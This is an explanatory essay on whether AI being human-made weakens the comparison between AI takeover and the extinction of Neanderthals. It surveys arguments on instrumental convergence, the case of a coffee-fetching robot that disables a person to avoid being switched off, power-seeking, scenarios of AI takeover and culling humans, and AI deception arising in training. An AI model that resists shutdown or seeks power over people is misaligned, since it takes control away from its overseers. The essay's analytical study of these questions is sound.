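# Does it matter that AI is human-made? The comparison between AI takeover and the extinction of other human species

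## The argument from extinct human species and the objection that AI is human-made

*Homo sapiens* is the only human species alive today, but for most of its existence there were others. A hundred thousand years ago, Neanderthals lived across Europe and western Asia, a related group called the Denisovans lived further east, and a small-bodied species, *Homo floresiensis*, lived on the Indonesian island of Flores. The Neanderthals, whom archaeologists know best, disappeared around 40,000 years ago, for reasons researchers still dispute.

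Some people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to be to humans what *Homo sapiens* was to those other species. They fear displacement, in which one population loses its place, resources or influence to another through conflict, competition, absorption or dependence. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over the future at humanity's expense, whether or not humans died out. The idea dates back at least to 1863, when the novelist Samuel Butler forecast that machines would come to rule over people. More recently, The Day asked schoolchildren in *A new species prepares to be born* whether humans can avoid the Neanderthals' fate, and suggested that a complex global economy might make us more fragile than hunter-gatherers were.

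A common reply is that Neanderthals did not design *Homo sapiens*, whereas people design AI, choose its traits and decide which versions to copy. Whether this difference lowers the danger, raises it or leaves it unchanged depends on what "human-made" means and which step of the argument the reply is meant to challenge.

### The second species argument

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and her co-author Nathan Young set the argument out in steps. In the version that Grace and Young (2024) give in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, it runs roughly as follows:

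1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans think and coordinate better than they do.
2. So if a new "species" comes along that outdoes humans at these things, it will dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

Step 1 is a claim about the past. *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a longer treatment by AI Impacts, supports it with the observation that when humans and other animals want the same land for different uses, humans tend to get their way. The argument depends mostly on step 2, which turns an explanation of how one species came to dominate into a rule about what any more capable newcomer would do, although there has been only one case to draw the rule from.

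Grace and Young list several objections. Elephants are far cleverer than beetles but have not come to dominate them in any obvious sense. Humans may also owe their position less to the individual brain than to culture, meaning the capacity to communicate and to store what earlier generations learned. The objection about culture is weaker than it first appears, because AI systems might also come to share and accumulate knowledge. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo expects cultural learning among AI systems to be one of the processes that carry them from human-level ability to well beyond it.

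Ngo called this the "second species" argument, and his version is more demanding than the four steps above. He argues that, unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, there is a significant chance that they will build AIs much more intelligent than humans, that those AIs will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, that their goals will conflict with ours, and that their development will lead to their gaining control of humanity's future. Grace and Young's list treats superior ability as enough and doesn't mention goals, while two of Ngo's four claims concern them. This difference bears on whether it matters that AI is human-made, because goals are among the things a maker might hope to choose.

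Other writers rely more on the comparison itself than on explicit premises. In his 2015 talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared Kanzi, an ape who had learned some 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He argued that fairly minor changes to the brain separate the two, since evolution had only about 250,000 generations to make them. Chimpanzees are about twice as strong as people, pound for pound, yet their fate now depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. In response to the suggestion that people could simply switch off a dangerous machine, Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never switched off humanity, though they had reasons to. Humans can anticipate a threat and plan around it, and he expected a superintelligent machine to be much better at this than we are.

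Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, preferred comparisons with aliens and gorillas. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagined a superior civilization sending a message that it would arrive in thirty to fifty years, and contrasted the panic that would follow with the mild response to the prospect of superintelligent AI. His better-known comparison is the "gorilla problem". Some ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have essentially no future beyond the one humans allow them. Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy alongside machines that are substantially more intelligent. A commenter on *The best lay argument is not a simple English Yud essay*, a LessWrong forum post about explaining AI risk to outsiders, quotes the gorilla problem as a model of plain writing.

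The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the shortest version of the argument in 2024. Its only premise is that artificial general intelligences (AGIs, systems with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities) would be like a second advanced species more powerful than our own, and its conclusion is only that this is scary. Carlsmith concedes that the logic is "very far from airtight" and values the comparison as an aid to intuition.

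### From losing control to dying out

Gorillas and chimpanzees survive but Neanderthals are extinct, so the two comparisons suggest different outcomes. The premises do not establish that whoever loses control also dies, though writers who move freely between the comparisons can leave that impression. Ngo's premises go only as far as AIs gaining control. AI Impacts mentions extinction in passing, as one of the things humans have done to other species, but concludes only that humans would lose control over the future and that the future would lose most of its value.

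Getting from there to extinction requires a further premise about what the stronger party wants or needs. Grace and Young point out that powerful countries have controlled weaker ones without wiping them out, and that most colonized countries eventually regained their independence. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* more directly challenges the assumption that more intelligent species "naturally" extinguish less intelligent ones. It accepts that one species has sometimes driven another extinct, but treats extinction by AI as having its own requirements, and proposes checkpoints at which people could notice the danger growing. On the other side, a contributor to Edge's *What do you think about machines that think?* (2015) thought that a superintelligence might remove us as unpleasantly as humans "presumably" removed the Neanderthals, through violent suppression, though this comparison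 depends heavily on that presumption being correct.

The fact that AI is human-made could affect the risk of takeover differently from the risk of extinction. A species bred to need its makers might still end up in charge of them but have little reason to kill them.

### The objection

Grace and Young illustrate their argument with a picture of an orangutan and ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. One reader in the LessWrong discussion replied that orangutans did not invent humans. The reader argued that the evolution of apes into humans differs in so many ways from a company training an AI system that it provides practically no evidence about AI training, and that if AI does turn out badly, it will be for other reasons.

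Defenders of the comparison already accept that AI is human-made. Russell observes that humans have some say over AI, as they would not over aliens, and Carlsmith notes in a parenthesis that in this case we get to build the aliens. Neither treats this as defeating the comparison. The economist Edoardo Campanella, in a 2024 commentary on the gorilla problem for the Taipei Times, draws both a warning and reassurance from the same fact. He warns that humans risk making a machine that outsmarts them "not by accident, but by design", and a few paragraphs later he takes comfort that AI is a product of human ingenuity, so its future is in our hands.

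He can do so because the objection, as usually stated, identifies a difference without explaining how that difference changes the result. It most naturally challenges the phrase "in the same way" in step 2. To show that AI would not dominate humans in the way that humans came to dominate other animals, the objector has to name something present in the evolved cases that is missing from the case of AI. Most of the candidates come from evolutionary biology, which has terms for distinguishing populations that someone breeds from those that no one does.

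### Selection, breeding and domestication

Natural selection is change in a population that happens because some heritable variants leave more copies than others, without anyone choosing among them. For example, a medicated shampoo kills most of the lice on a child's head, but a few with an inherited resistance survive and lay eggs. After some years of this, the shampoo stops working, although no one intended to breed resistant lice.

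In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: the members of a population vary, offspring resemble their parents, and some variants reproduce more than others. A population that meets all three will evolve by selection. Dandelions on a lawn meet them. Some plants flower close to the ground and others on tall stalks, and seedlings resemble the parent plant. The mower cuts the tall ones before they set seed, so over the years the lawn fills with low dandelions. Lewontin's conditions don't include genes or bodies, so people can ask whether software meets them too.

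Fitness here means the rate at which a variant leaves copies of itself in a given environment. It has no fixed connection with strength, intelligence or merit. A low-growing dandelion does well on a lawn but badly in an uncut meadow, where taller plants shade it.

In artificial selection, a breeder decides which variants reproduce, as when a gardener saves seed only from the sweetest tomatoes. Variation and heredity work as they do in natural selection, but success depends on the gardener's taste. Domestication is the longer process in which keepers control a population's reproduction and so shape it to their purposes. For example, many wool breeds of sheep no longer shed their fleece and suffer if nobody shears them.

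Domestication can also end. An animal population is feral when it descends from domestic stock but lives and breeds outside human control. City pigeons are feral because their ancestors escaped from dovecotes, where people kept them for food. The pigeons that now leave the most chicks are those best at nesting on ledges and feeding on litter. By analogy, feral AI would be AI systems that copy themselves and vary outside human control.

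### What "human-made" covers

These terms make it possible to distinguish six claims that people may be making when they call AI human-made. The claims do not all support the same conclusion.

One difference is that AI has no history of natural selection. Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* both descended from long lines of ancestors that had competed for food, mates and territory. An AI system has no such ancestors, so it has no obvious source for a drive to outdo rivals. This seems to make a takeover less likely, unless a system can come to behave similarly for another reason. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to preserve themselves and gain resources, would be one such reason.

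Another is that the makers of AI choose its traits, which no Neanderthal could do for *Homo sapiens*. This also looks reassuring, but "choose" overstates the control developers now have. Bostrom contrasts older expert systems, in which programmers wrote in each item of knowledge and got out only what they had put in, with machine learning, in which an algorithm learns from data. Grace and Young describe the AI systems of 2024 as the product of repeated modifications to random systems in the direction of desired behaviour, and say that developers do not understand their inner mechanisms. That is closer to the gardener with the tomatoes than to an engineer with a blueprint. It need not be alarming, since Grace and Young observe that people have long used and improved biological products without deep knowledge of how they work.

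Makers also control copying. A company decides whether its model runs on more machines, and can withdraw it. As long as this holds, an AI system cannot spread by itself as an invasive species does, which is some reason to think it safer. Elad Gil, a technology investor, sets a similar threshold in *AI safety technology vs species threats*, where he says that AI would shift from a tool to something like digital life when it writes its own code and evolves. But control over copying is divided among competitors, and Grace and Young warn that competition can favour whatever behaviour survives well, including behaviour that none of them would have chosen.

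Training on human writing may give an AI some human values and manners, a kinship that no alien would have, but the AI also learns from everything else people have written. Stephen Abram, a contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, describes AI as based on humanity's whole trove of information, both good and evil. Carlsmith worries that AIs may seem more human-like than they are, because developers will train them to seem human-like and the AIs may have incentives to exaggerate the resemblance. That would make the resemblance poor evidence of kinship.

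AI also depends on human infrastructure, including power stations, chip factories, data centres and the people who run them, whereas *Homo sapiens* never needed Neanderthals to survive. An AI that needs humans to keep it running has a strong reason to keep them alive, at least until it can manage without them, and Gil suggests that advances in robotics might be sufficient to make AI a threat to the whole species. People also come to depend on AI, and Bostrom remarks that switching a system off is not so easy once they do. He asks where the off switch to the internet is.

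Finally, developers build AI to do human work, which seems to be a reason to expect danger. In ecology, a niche is the set of resources and conditions that a population lives on, and competition is strongest where niches overlap. Elephants and beetles want largely different things, which may be why the elephants' intelligence has done beetles little harm. Evolved species often diverge until they compete less, but AI developers aim for overlap. In a survey of experts, Bostrom and his colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as the ability to perform almost any job at least as well as an adult human. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in a 2017 blog post quoted by AI Impacts that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have.

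Writers who weigh these claims differently reach four views. The first is that origin is irrelevant, because the danger comes from what a system can do and what it pursues. The second is that AI's lack of an evolutionary past protects us, because rivalry and the urge to dominate are products of natural selection and a machine has no reason to share them. The third is that human origin adds danger, because people are building AI to take over the roles they depend on, and can copy and alter it far faster than any species evolves. The fourth is that domestication protects us, because AI will come to suit humans as long as they decide which systems multiply, much as sheep and wheat have.

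## The view that origin makes no difference

Suppose two AI systems are identical down to the last number in memory, but a company trained one and the other arose among programs that had copied themselves for a million years with nobody in charge. The two would do the same things in the same situation, so origin can change how dangerous a system is only by affecting what the system can do and what it pursues. People who think origin makes no difference expect those effects to be too small to protect us.

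Proponents of this view can more easily explain how AI could become able to take over, since developers are trying to make it as capable as they can. It is harder to explain why a machine built to work for people would pursue anything that sets it against them, and the usual explanation is instrumental convergence.

### Self-preservation without a survival instinct

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He had in mind any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. In a talk the same year, which he later posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he said that he didn't care what the goal was, or whether engineers had used neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. His example was a robot that plays chess, and the reasoning goes as follows:

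1. The robot ranks possible futures by how much successful chess it plays in them.
2. A robot that someone has switched off plays no chess, so futures in which it is off rank very low.
3. The robot chooses actions that lead to higher-ranked futures. If it can see a way to stop people switching it off, it has a reason to use it.
4. More energy, matter and computing time would allow more or better chess, so it also has a reason to acquire them. A goal that mentions only chess gives it no reason to care who loses them.

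The same reasoning applies to changes in the goal itself. In another of Omohundro's examples, an agent that loves books has reason to guard against any change that would make it want to burn them.

None of these steps involves fear of death or a history of competition. Omohundro did discuss evolution, but as one of several pressures that push agents in the same direction. Suppose someone prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. They could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere they liked better. Rivals can exploit such inconsistencies, and over time natural selection tends to remove them from a species, as losses remove them from a market. Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to inspect itself and remove its own inconsistencies before any rival found them. If so, an AI without an evolutionary past could still come to behave like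 an efficient competitor.

Bostrom stated the thesis more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Omohundro had called such tendencies "drives". Bostrom thought the word misleading because it suggests an urge, and an agent can have reasons to do something without feeling an urge to do it, as most people do when they fill in a tax return.

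Bostrom thought that origin mattered in some ways. An evolved alien would probably care about food, injury and offspring, and perhaps about its standing in a group, whereas an AI need not care about any of these. He concluded that an AI could be much stranger than an alien. But the AI would still have reasons to survive, because those depend only on its having some goal that extends into the future. In his 2014 book, which Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Convergence?*, Bostrom went further and argued that instrumental convergence gives us reason to regard existential catastrophe as the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine.

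Stuart Russell's version is about a robot that fetches coffee. He presented it in an online argument with Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, which is preserved in the forum post *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The robot gets a reward only for delivering coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. If the chance of being switched off is 1 percent, the robot delivers the coffee 99 times in 100 when it leaves the person alone and every time when it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore the best policy, and it would be even if the chance were one in a million. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred, desire for power or built-in survival instinct.

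### When the reasons are strong enough

Russell's example shows that self-protective behaviour does not require an evolved drive, but it doesn't show that real machines would attack people, because the robot in the example risks nothing by protecting itself. Zador objected that killing humans would be risky, since they would retaliate. That risk can make peaceful behaviour the better way for the robot to achieve the same goal. If attacking the person brings a 5 percent chance that others destroy the robot before it delivers the coffee, attacking succeeds 95 times in 100, while leaving the person alone succeeds 99 times.

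The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's statement moves from the claim that certain things would be useful to an agent to the claim that the agent will pursue them. A large sum of money would help with nearly any plan, yet few people rob banks to get it.

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith sets out what an AI would need in order to have good reason to attempt a takeover. It would have to make plans and act on them, and care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. For example, a robot that must bring coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a year. The AI would also have to judge the attempt better than the alternatives, given its chance of success, how bad failure would be, and how well the AI could do by cooperating.

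Carlsmith expects developers to build in much of this deliberately. An assistant that can run a company has to make plans and aim at results months away. Human design doesn't look like a safeguard here, since the abilities that make an AI useful are also the ones it would need to take over. But he thinks the classic argument depends heavily on the further assumption that some AIs will be able to take over very easily and in many ways. For a weaker AI, what it would lose by failing and gain by cooperating could determine whether it tries, and so could any aversion to lying or killing that it acquired in training.

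Russell himself proposes that developers remove the incentive to resist. In his design, the robot's goal is to satisfy human preferences, but it is uncertain what they are and learns about them from what people do. Suppose it is considering an action and estimates a 60 percent chance that its owner would value the result at +10 and a 40 percent chance of −10. Acting at once has an average value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner will allow a good action and switch the robot off before a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Russell (2019) presents a general theorem that such a robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. The incentive weakens as the robot becomes more certain of the owner's preferences, or if the owner often chooses badly.

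Either side can read this result as support. The robot is safe because of its goal and its uncertainty, and a robot with the same goal and uncertainty would be equally safe if nobody had designed it. But designers can try to build in that uncertainty, and the Neanderthals had no such chance with *Homo sapiens*.

LeCun thought designers would build in safeguards. He compared an AI without them to a car without brakes, and asked why anyone would be stupid enough to build one. He also argued that AI should be easier to control than people or companies, because engineers can change its objectives directly instead of relying on laws and punishment. He gave the example of Facebook, which had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell took the same example as proof that a competent company had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both readings seem fair, but Facebook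 could correct the objective because its software did nothing to prevent it. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said the disagreement was about whether people can handle the gap between the goals they intend and the goals a machine ends up with.

### Grown rather than designed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, think developers are nowhere near being able to control superhuman AI. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that losing control is the default outcome of building it, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's second chapter is called "Grown, Not Crafted", and its online companion, *Resources for Chapter 2*, explains that AIs are unlike traditional handcrafted software and violate many assumptions people make about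 human inventions.

A language model is roughly a very long list of numbers that determine what text it produces from a given input. The numbers start out random. A training program gives the model a passage, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, over an enormous amount of text, and in later rounds it adjusts the numbers towards answers that people rate highly. Engineers write the training program and choose the data, but they do not write the numbers, so a human-made model can turn out differently from what anyone intended.

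Developers test their models and reject versions that behave badly, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this reveals much about a model's goals. As the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases their reasoning in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), knowing that a mind came from natural selection, or from training on data, tells you little about what it will want outside the conditions that shaped it. Soares usually illustrates this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it did not make people aim to have as many as possible. It gave them sexual desire, among other things, which led to children until people invented contraception. If training works similarly, a model might behave well throughout training and pursue something else once it has new options. An evolved mind and a trained one would then be equally hard to predict, which is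 as close as Yudkowsky and Soares's argument comes to making origin irrelevant.

Critics reply that Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to the wrong kind of selection. The forum post *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* compares it to dog breeding. Dogs adapted to the environments people made for them, and nobody thinks breeding failed because dogs don't try to maximize their genetic fitness. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had earlier imagined people breeding humans for friendliness and willingness to accept correction. He thought the resulting humans would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, and that if the cleverest of the friendly ones kept running the process carefully, it might not break down until far beyond present human abilities.

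Yudkowsky called Christiano's post as a whole a solid contribution, but a critic who raised the breeding argument again after the book appeared complained that they had found no answer to it from MIRI. The closest thing to an answer is the general claim in Hanson's paraphrase, which would also apply to breeding. Breeders who select dogs for gentleness see how the dogs treat a family that feeds them and can lock them out, but not how they would treat a family they had the power to rule. This is a reason to doubt that good behaviour under supervision will last, though not a reason to expect that it won't.

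In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu complain that the book supports its account of AI goals with almost no empirical research. The essay is partly a defence of their own work, published on the website of their AI company, Mechanize, in response to critics who say that this work will destroy the world. Their complaint still has force. Because nobody designs a model's goals in detail, they could differ from the intended ones, but only experiments on trained models can show how often they do and by how much.

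### Trade, violence and the Neanderthals

Even an AI whose goals differ from ours might have no reason to fight us. Barnett had argued this in July 2024 in the comments under Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good. He claimed that taking over the world by force would usually leave an AI worse off than gaining power lawfully. An AI that wanted paperclips, the stock example of a pointless goal, could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services and buy paperclips in vast numbers. War is wasteful, and the AI might lose. Other AIs would resist a takeover that threatened their own plans, so a future war might have humans and AIs on both sides.

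Barnett also thought that the argument from instrumental convergence proved too much. If powerful agents always had reason to seize control from those with different values, history would contain many more attempts than it does. His own values differed at least somewhat from those of almost everyone else on Earth, yet the rest of the world had not violently disempowered him. This reasoning would apply just as well to evolved aliens, so a person can think origin irrelevant and still be fairly calm about AI.

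Erich Grunewald replied that the same considerations had applied to *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals. Violence was dangerous, the Neanderthals had a strong motive to fight back, and peaceful trade might have avoided the risks. No single human was in charge, and humans probably often fought one another. The Neanderthals still died out, which Grunewald attributed largely to human actions, although researchers dispute the causes. He added that AIs might compete with people for land and energy, and might far outnumber us and multiply faster. He called the comparison inconclusive and only one reason among several.

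Grunewald's reply works against anyone who thinks that the losses from war and the gains from trade always protect the weaker side. It is weaker against Barnett's point about lawful alternatives, because no court or police force could enforce a bargain between bands of Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens*. Modern institutions can enforce bargains, and an AI could profit from using them. But that protects people only while the institutions can restrain the AIs. Barnett's own safety among strangers depends on a similar condition, that none of them is vastly more powerful than everyone else combined. Bostrom acknowledged that rivals of similar power complicate the case for convergence, and an AI without such rivals would have less need to bargain.

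Barnett answered by separating two claims:

- **The "sometimes" claim:** when two populations live alongside each other, the less intelligent one sometimes dies out through competition and violence with the more intelligent one.
- **The "by default" claim:** the more intelligent population generally develops instrumental goals that lead to the other's extinction, unless the two share values.

He accepted the "sometimes" claim as clearly true and said Grunewald's example supported it. He rejected the "by default" claim, which he thought was popular among effective altruists.

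One case of the right kind is enough to show that something sometimes happens. The Neanderthals are such a case only if they were less intelligent than *Homo sapiens* and competition or violence contributed to their extinction. Barnett remarked in passing that the evidence for their lower intelligence is rather weak. If he is right, their extinction is a poor example even of the claim he accepted. It would still show that one human species can disappear after another arrives, but *Homo sapiens* might have had an advantage in numbers or organization, or no general advantage at all.

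The "by default" claim needs much more evidence. One extinction can't establish how often such meetings end in extinction, especially when people chose the example because it ended that way. The claim also specifies a mechanism, but even if *Homo sapiens* did cause the extinction, bands that hunted the same animals could have done so without any goal that involved the Neanderthals, or any awareness that the Neanderthals were disappearing. Testing the exception for shared values would require comparing outcomes between cases in which values differed and cases in which they didn't, and the Neanderthals provide at most one of these two kinds of case.

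In another forum discussion, a participant imagined that people brought the Neanderthals back, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than us, and integrated them into society. Their numbers grew until they could defeat us if they united. The participant still doubted that they would wipe us out in the near or medium term, even if their values differed substantially from ours, and asked for a specific account of why they would. Someone replied that a takeover seemed reasonably likely even if extinction after it did not. These Neanderthals are human-made, but the example is reassuring mostly because they share a society with us, and their origin adds little to that reassurance.

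In the discussion with Barnett, Owen Cotton-Barratt raised the possibility of a peaceful takeover. AIs might legally acquire nearly everything, then decide that humans use too many resources, reduce their rights and cull them to a small population in something like a nature reserve. Barnett was less troubled by peaceful takeovers. He imagined robots that behave and feel exactly as humans do but are made of silicon, and argued that we should let them get rich legally, as we let people. Cotton-Barratt agreed about the robots' rights, but thought that creators have responsibilities to consider before such systems exist. He argued that if an oracle told us a roomful of babies would become extremely influential, we should take more care than usual in raising them. For him, AI's human origin matters because it makes people responsible for what they create, whether or not it makes AI safer.

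### What an analogy can establish

Barnett also objects more broadly that comparisons with animals and aliens make people think they have a model of how AI will behave when they don't. He thinks writers pick the comparisons for the picture they want. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra once likened training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack you viciously as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He says anyone who predicts from past cases should collect all the relevant ones and work out how often each outcome occurred. For the second species argument, this would mean counting the chimpanzees, who survive, as well as the Neanderthals.

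Barnett instead expects AIs to enter society as assistants, colleagues and friends, and people to inspect them and select the ones they trust. He says that this description is not itself an argument. One commenter replied that extrapolating from the AI of 2024 is also a kind of analogy, only less direct. Another pointed out that developers may train future systems in an entirely different way, in which case the good behavior of today's models would be little evidence of how future ones will behave.

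A better defence of analogies uses them only as counterexamples to general claims. Some reassurances about AI rest on such claims, for example that nobody destroys a potential trading partner, or that a population whose members quarrel among themselves cannot displace another. A single counterexample refutes a claim like this, however unlike AI it is in other respects. If *Homo sapiens* did drive the Neanderthals to extinction, that is a counterexample to both. Barnett accepts this use of analogies. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison conveys the logical possibility of an AI with the wrong goals, and objects only when people treat it as evidence that such an AI is likely.

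## The view that machines without an evolutionary past will not compete with us

Barnett complained that writers choose animal comparisons to suit the picture they want. Zador and LeCun think there is a more basic mistake. Every highly intelligent creature we know of is a product of natural selection, so people can easily mistake the effects of selection for effects of intelligence. In their 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that the urge to dominate grows out of a survival instinct, which animals evolved but AI has had no occasion to acquire.

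### Intelligence without a wish to survive

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. The goal has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, since animals that made no effort to survive and breed left few descendants. Intelligence helped our ancestors survive, as horns help other animals, and it also helped individuals gain rank in primate groups that were often violent. Zador and LeCun think this is why people expect anything intelligent to seek power. In AI, they write, "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so it can serve whatever goals people set. They expect people to turn AI into weapons, but think those weapons would remain under human command.

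Zador and LeCun's best example is the elephant. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy. The males live in looser groups and often fight for dominance, because only the strongest mate. The males are presumably no cleverer than the females, so intelligence can't explain the difference. Zador and LeCun suggest that testosterone is a better explanation.

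This is good evidence that an intelligent creature need not try to dominate others. But female elephants have undergone natural selection for as long as males have, so an evolutionary past doesn't always produce a drive to dominate. Selection favours fighting when it helps an animal leave more offspring. To predict how a machine will behave, we would need to know what its training rewards, and not only that it lacks an evolutionary past.

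The argument also doesn't show that a machine without a survival instinct would have no reason to survive. Russell's coffee robot has no such instinct, but it has a reason to stop people switching it off. Zador and LeCun explain why a machine wouldn't value survival for its own sake, but they draw a broader conclusion than that.

The psychologist Steven Pinker considers "superintelligence" an incoherent term with a comic-book prefix, as the philosopher Maarten Boudry reports in *What Does AI Want?* (2026). Boudry takes the term's popularity as a sign that the debate needs more cognitive science, because someone can know how neural networks work without knowing what it takes for a system to have goals or interests. Boudry may be right, but a system could outdo people at planning, programming and persuasion whether or not these abilities lie on a single scale.

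### What training selects

Boudry draws on *The Resource Frame*, an essay by the engineer Eric Drexler (AI Prospects, revised January 2026), which compares the two kinds of selection in more detail. Natural selection acts on whole organisms. A fox that starves before it breeds contributes nothing to later foxes, so today's foxes inherited every feature from an unbroken line of animals that lived long enough to breed.

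Drexler argues that selection in machine learning acts on parts and methods. The training program adjusts a model's numbers, or parameters, to reduce its errors on a set of tasks. Researchers keep the architectures, or ways of arranging those numbers, that learn efficiently, and the training procedures and data that reliably produce useful systems. None of these choices rewards a system for staying in existence. Even a poor intermediate version of a model is useful, because the training program uses its errors to determine which way to adjust the numbers.

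Successful features also spread differently among AI systems than among species. A laboratory can read about a rival's new architecture and adopt it, whereas bats had to evolve wings independently of birds. Many AI products now combine several models, some of which start up for a brief task and then stop, so it isn't obvious which part would be trying to preserve itself.

Drexler concludes that current methods do not produce survival drives by default. He grants that AI systems can pursue goals, and that the argument from instrumental convergence is correct when its conditions hold. One condition is that the system acts on a final goal, rather than only reasoning about one when asked. He thinks developers can get the benefits of very capable AI without meeting that condition, by having some models draft plans, people choose among them, and other models carry out tasks with limited authority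 and resources.

He also argues that people who think capable AI is inherently dangerous have a heavier burden of proof than he does. They must show that every sufficiently capable system would become a dangerous agent, whereas he needs to show only that some would not. This counts against the claim that danger is unavoidable, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, because developers who can build a limited system can also build an autonomous one, and a single powerful autonomous system might be enough for a takeover.

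Others dispute the account of selection itself. Boudry's earlier essay *The selfish machine* discusses the claim by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition among companies and militaries already subjects AI to natural selection. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, in *Engineering and Responsibility* (2025), objects to any use of biological metaphors for engineered systems. She argues that being able to engineer something gives people a different kind of responsibility from any they have towards true evolution. Her objection applies to reassuring comparisons with evolution as well as alarming ones, but it concerns who is responsible for the result and does little to predict what the result will be.

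### Selection for usefulness

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, the systems theorist Francis Heylighen (2026) goes further than Drexler and argues that the way people select AI makes it submissive. He starts from autopoiesis, or self-production, the process by which a living body constantly rebuilds its own parts. The body dies if this process stops, and natural selection has therefore given animals internal warnings that work faster than selection does. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it.

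A language model has nothing like this. If its data centre loses power, the model stops and does nothing to restore the supply. The staff and the hardware do that. People keep the models that satisfy them, and in training they reward the answers they like. Heylighen thinks this makes AI the opposite of selfish or competitive, so that flattery is a more realistic worry than rebellion.

He adds that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model asked to continue the words "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly produce something like "morally wrong", because people usually write about killing that way. For the same reason, he thinks, a model that designs a paperclip factory would never propose human bodies as raw material.

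Heylighen disagrees with Zador, LeCun and Drexler, who treat intelligence and goals as separate. Zador and LeCun find that separation reassuring, since it means that a machine has only the goals people give it. Heylighen thinks such a machine would be dangerous if it could be built, but that nobody can build one because there are too many possible plans to search. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, so a game of 60 turns allows about 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences. Any intelligent system has to ignore nearly all the possibilities, and he argues that it needs values to identify the ones that matter. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and countless other things, and would never finish.

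This is a good objection to the idea of a machine that calculates the best possible plan, but a machine could be dangerous without doing that. Chess programs beat the best human players while examining only a tiny fraction of the possible games. A homeowner who can't list every way to lose a house can still understand why to lock the door. Similarly, a machine could notice that a particular person was about to switch it off.

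Heylighen also acknowledges that if people began to select AI agents for their ability to grow and reproduce independently, the agents could evolve values that conflict with ours and might compete with us for electricity. He therefore advises against giving them the power to replicate.

### Two meanings of "goal"

Boudry thinks the debate has gone wrong partly because people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature's goals are drives that persist from one situation to the next and belong to a self that tries to stay alive. A program's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context. For example, a hungry fox looks for food, but a chatbot does nothing until it has a question to answer.

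Boudry makes a similar point about deception. A moth whose wings imitate something else does not know it is deceiving anyone, but the deception still serves an interest, because the genes for those wings become more common when it works. He argues that a "deceptive" language model has no such interest, because once a company has deployed it, whether it is copied again does not depend on whether it fools the person it is talking to.

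Boudry was replying to three researchers who had warned about AI that evolves by selection. They answered that deception already emerges from training and that AI systems may soon use it to gain leverage over people. He insists that only the appearance of deception emerges, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to feel love.

Boudry concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough, and this concession matters more than his definition. Someone who loses their savings to a lying program is just as poor whether or not the program had anything to gain. Boudry notes that a virus may not "want" to kill you but can do plenty of damage. His distinction is more useful as a prediction. A lasting drive should show up across many situations, while a narrow goal tied to one context should disappear when that context changes.

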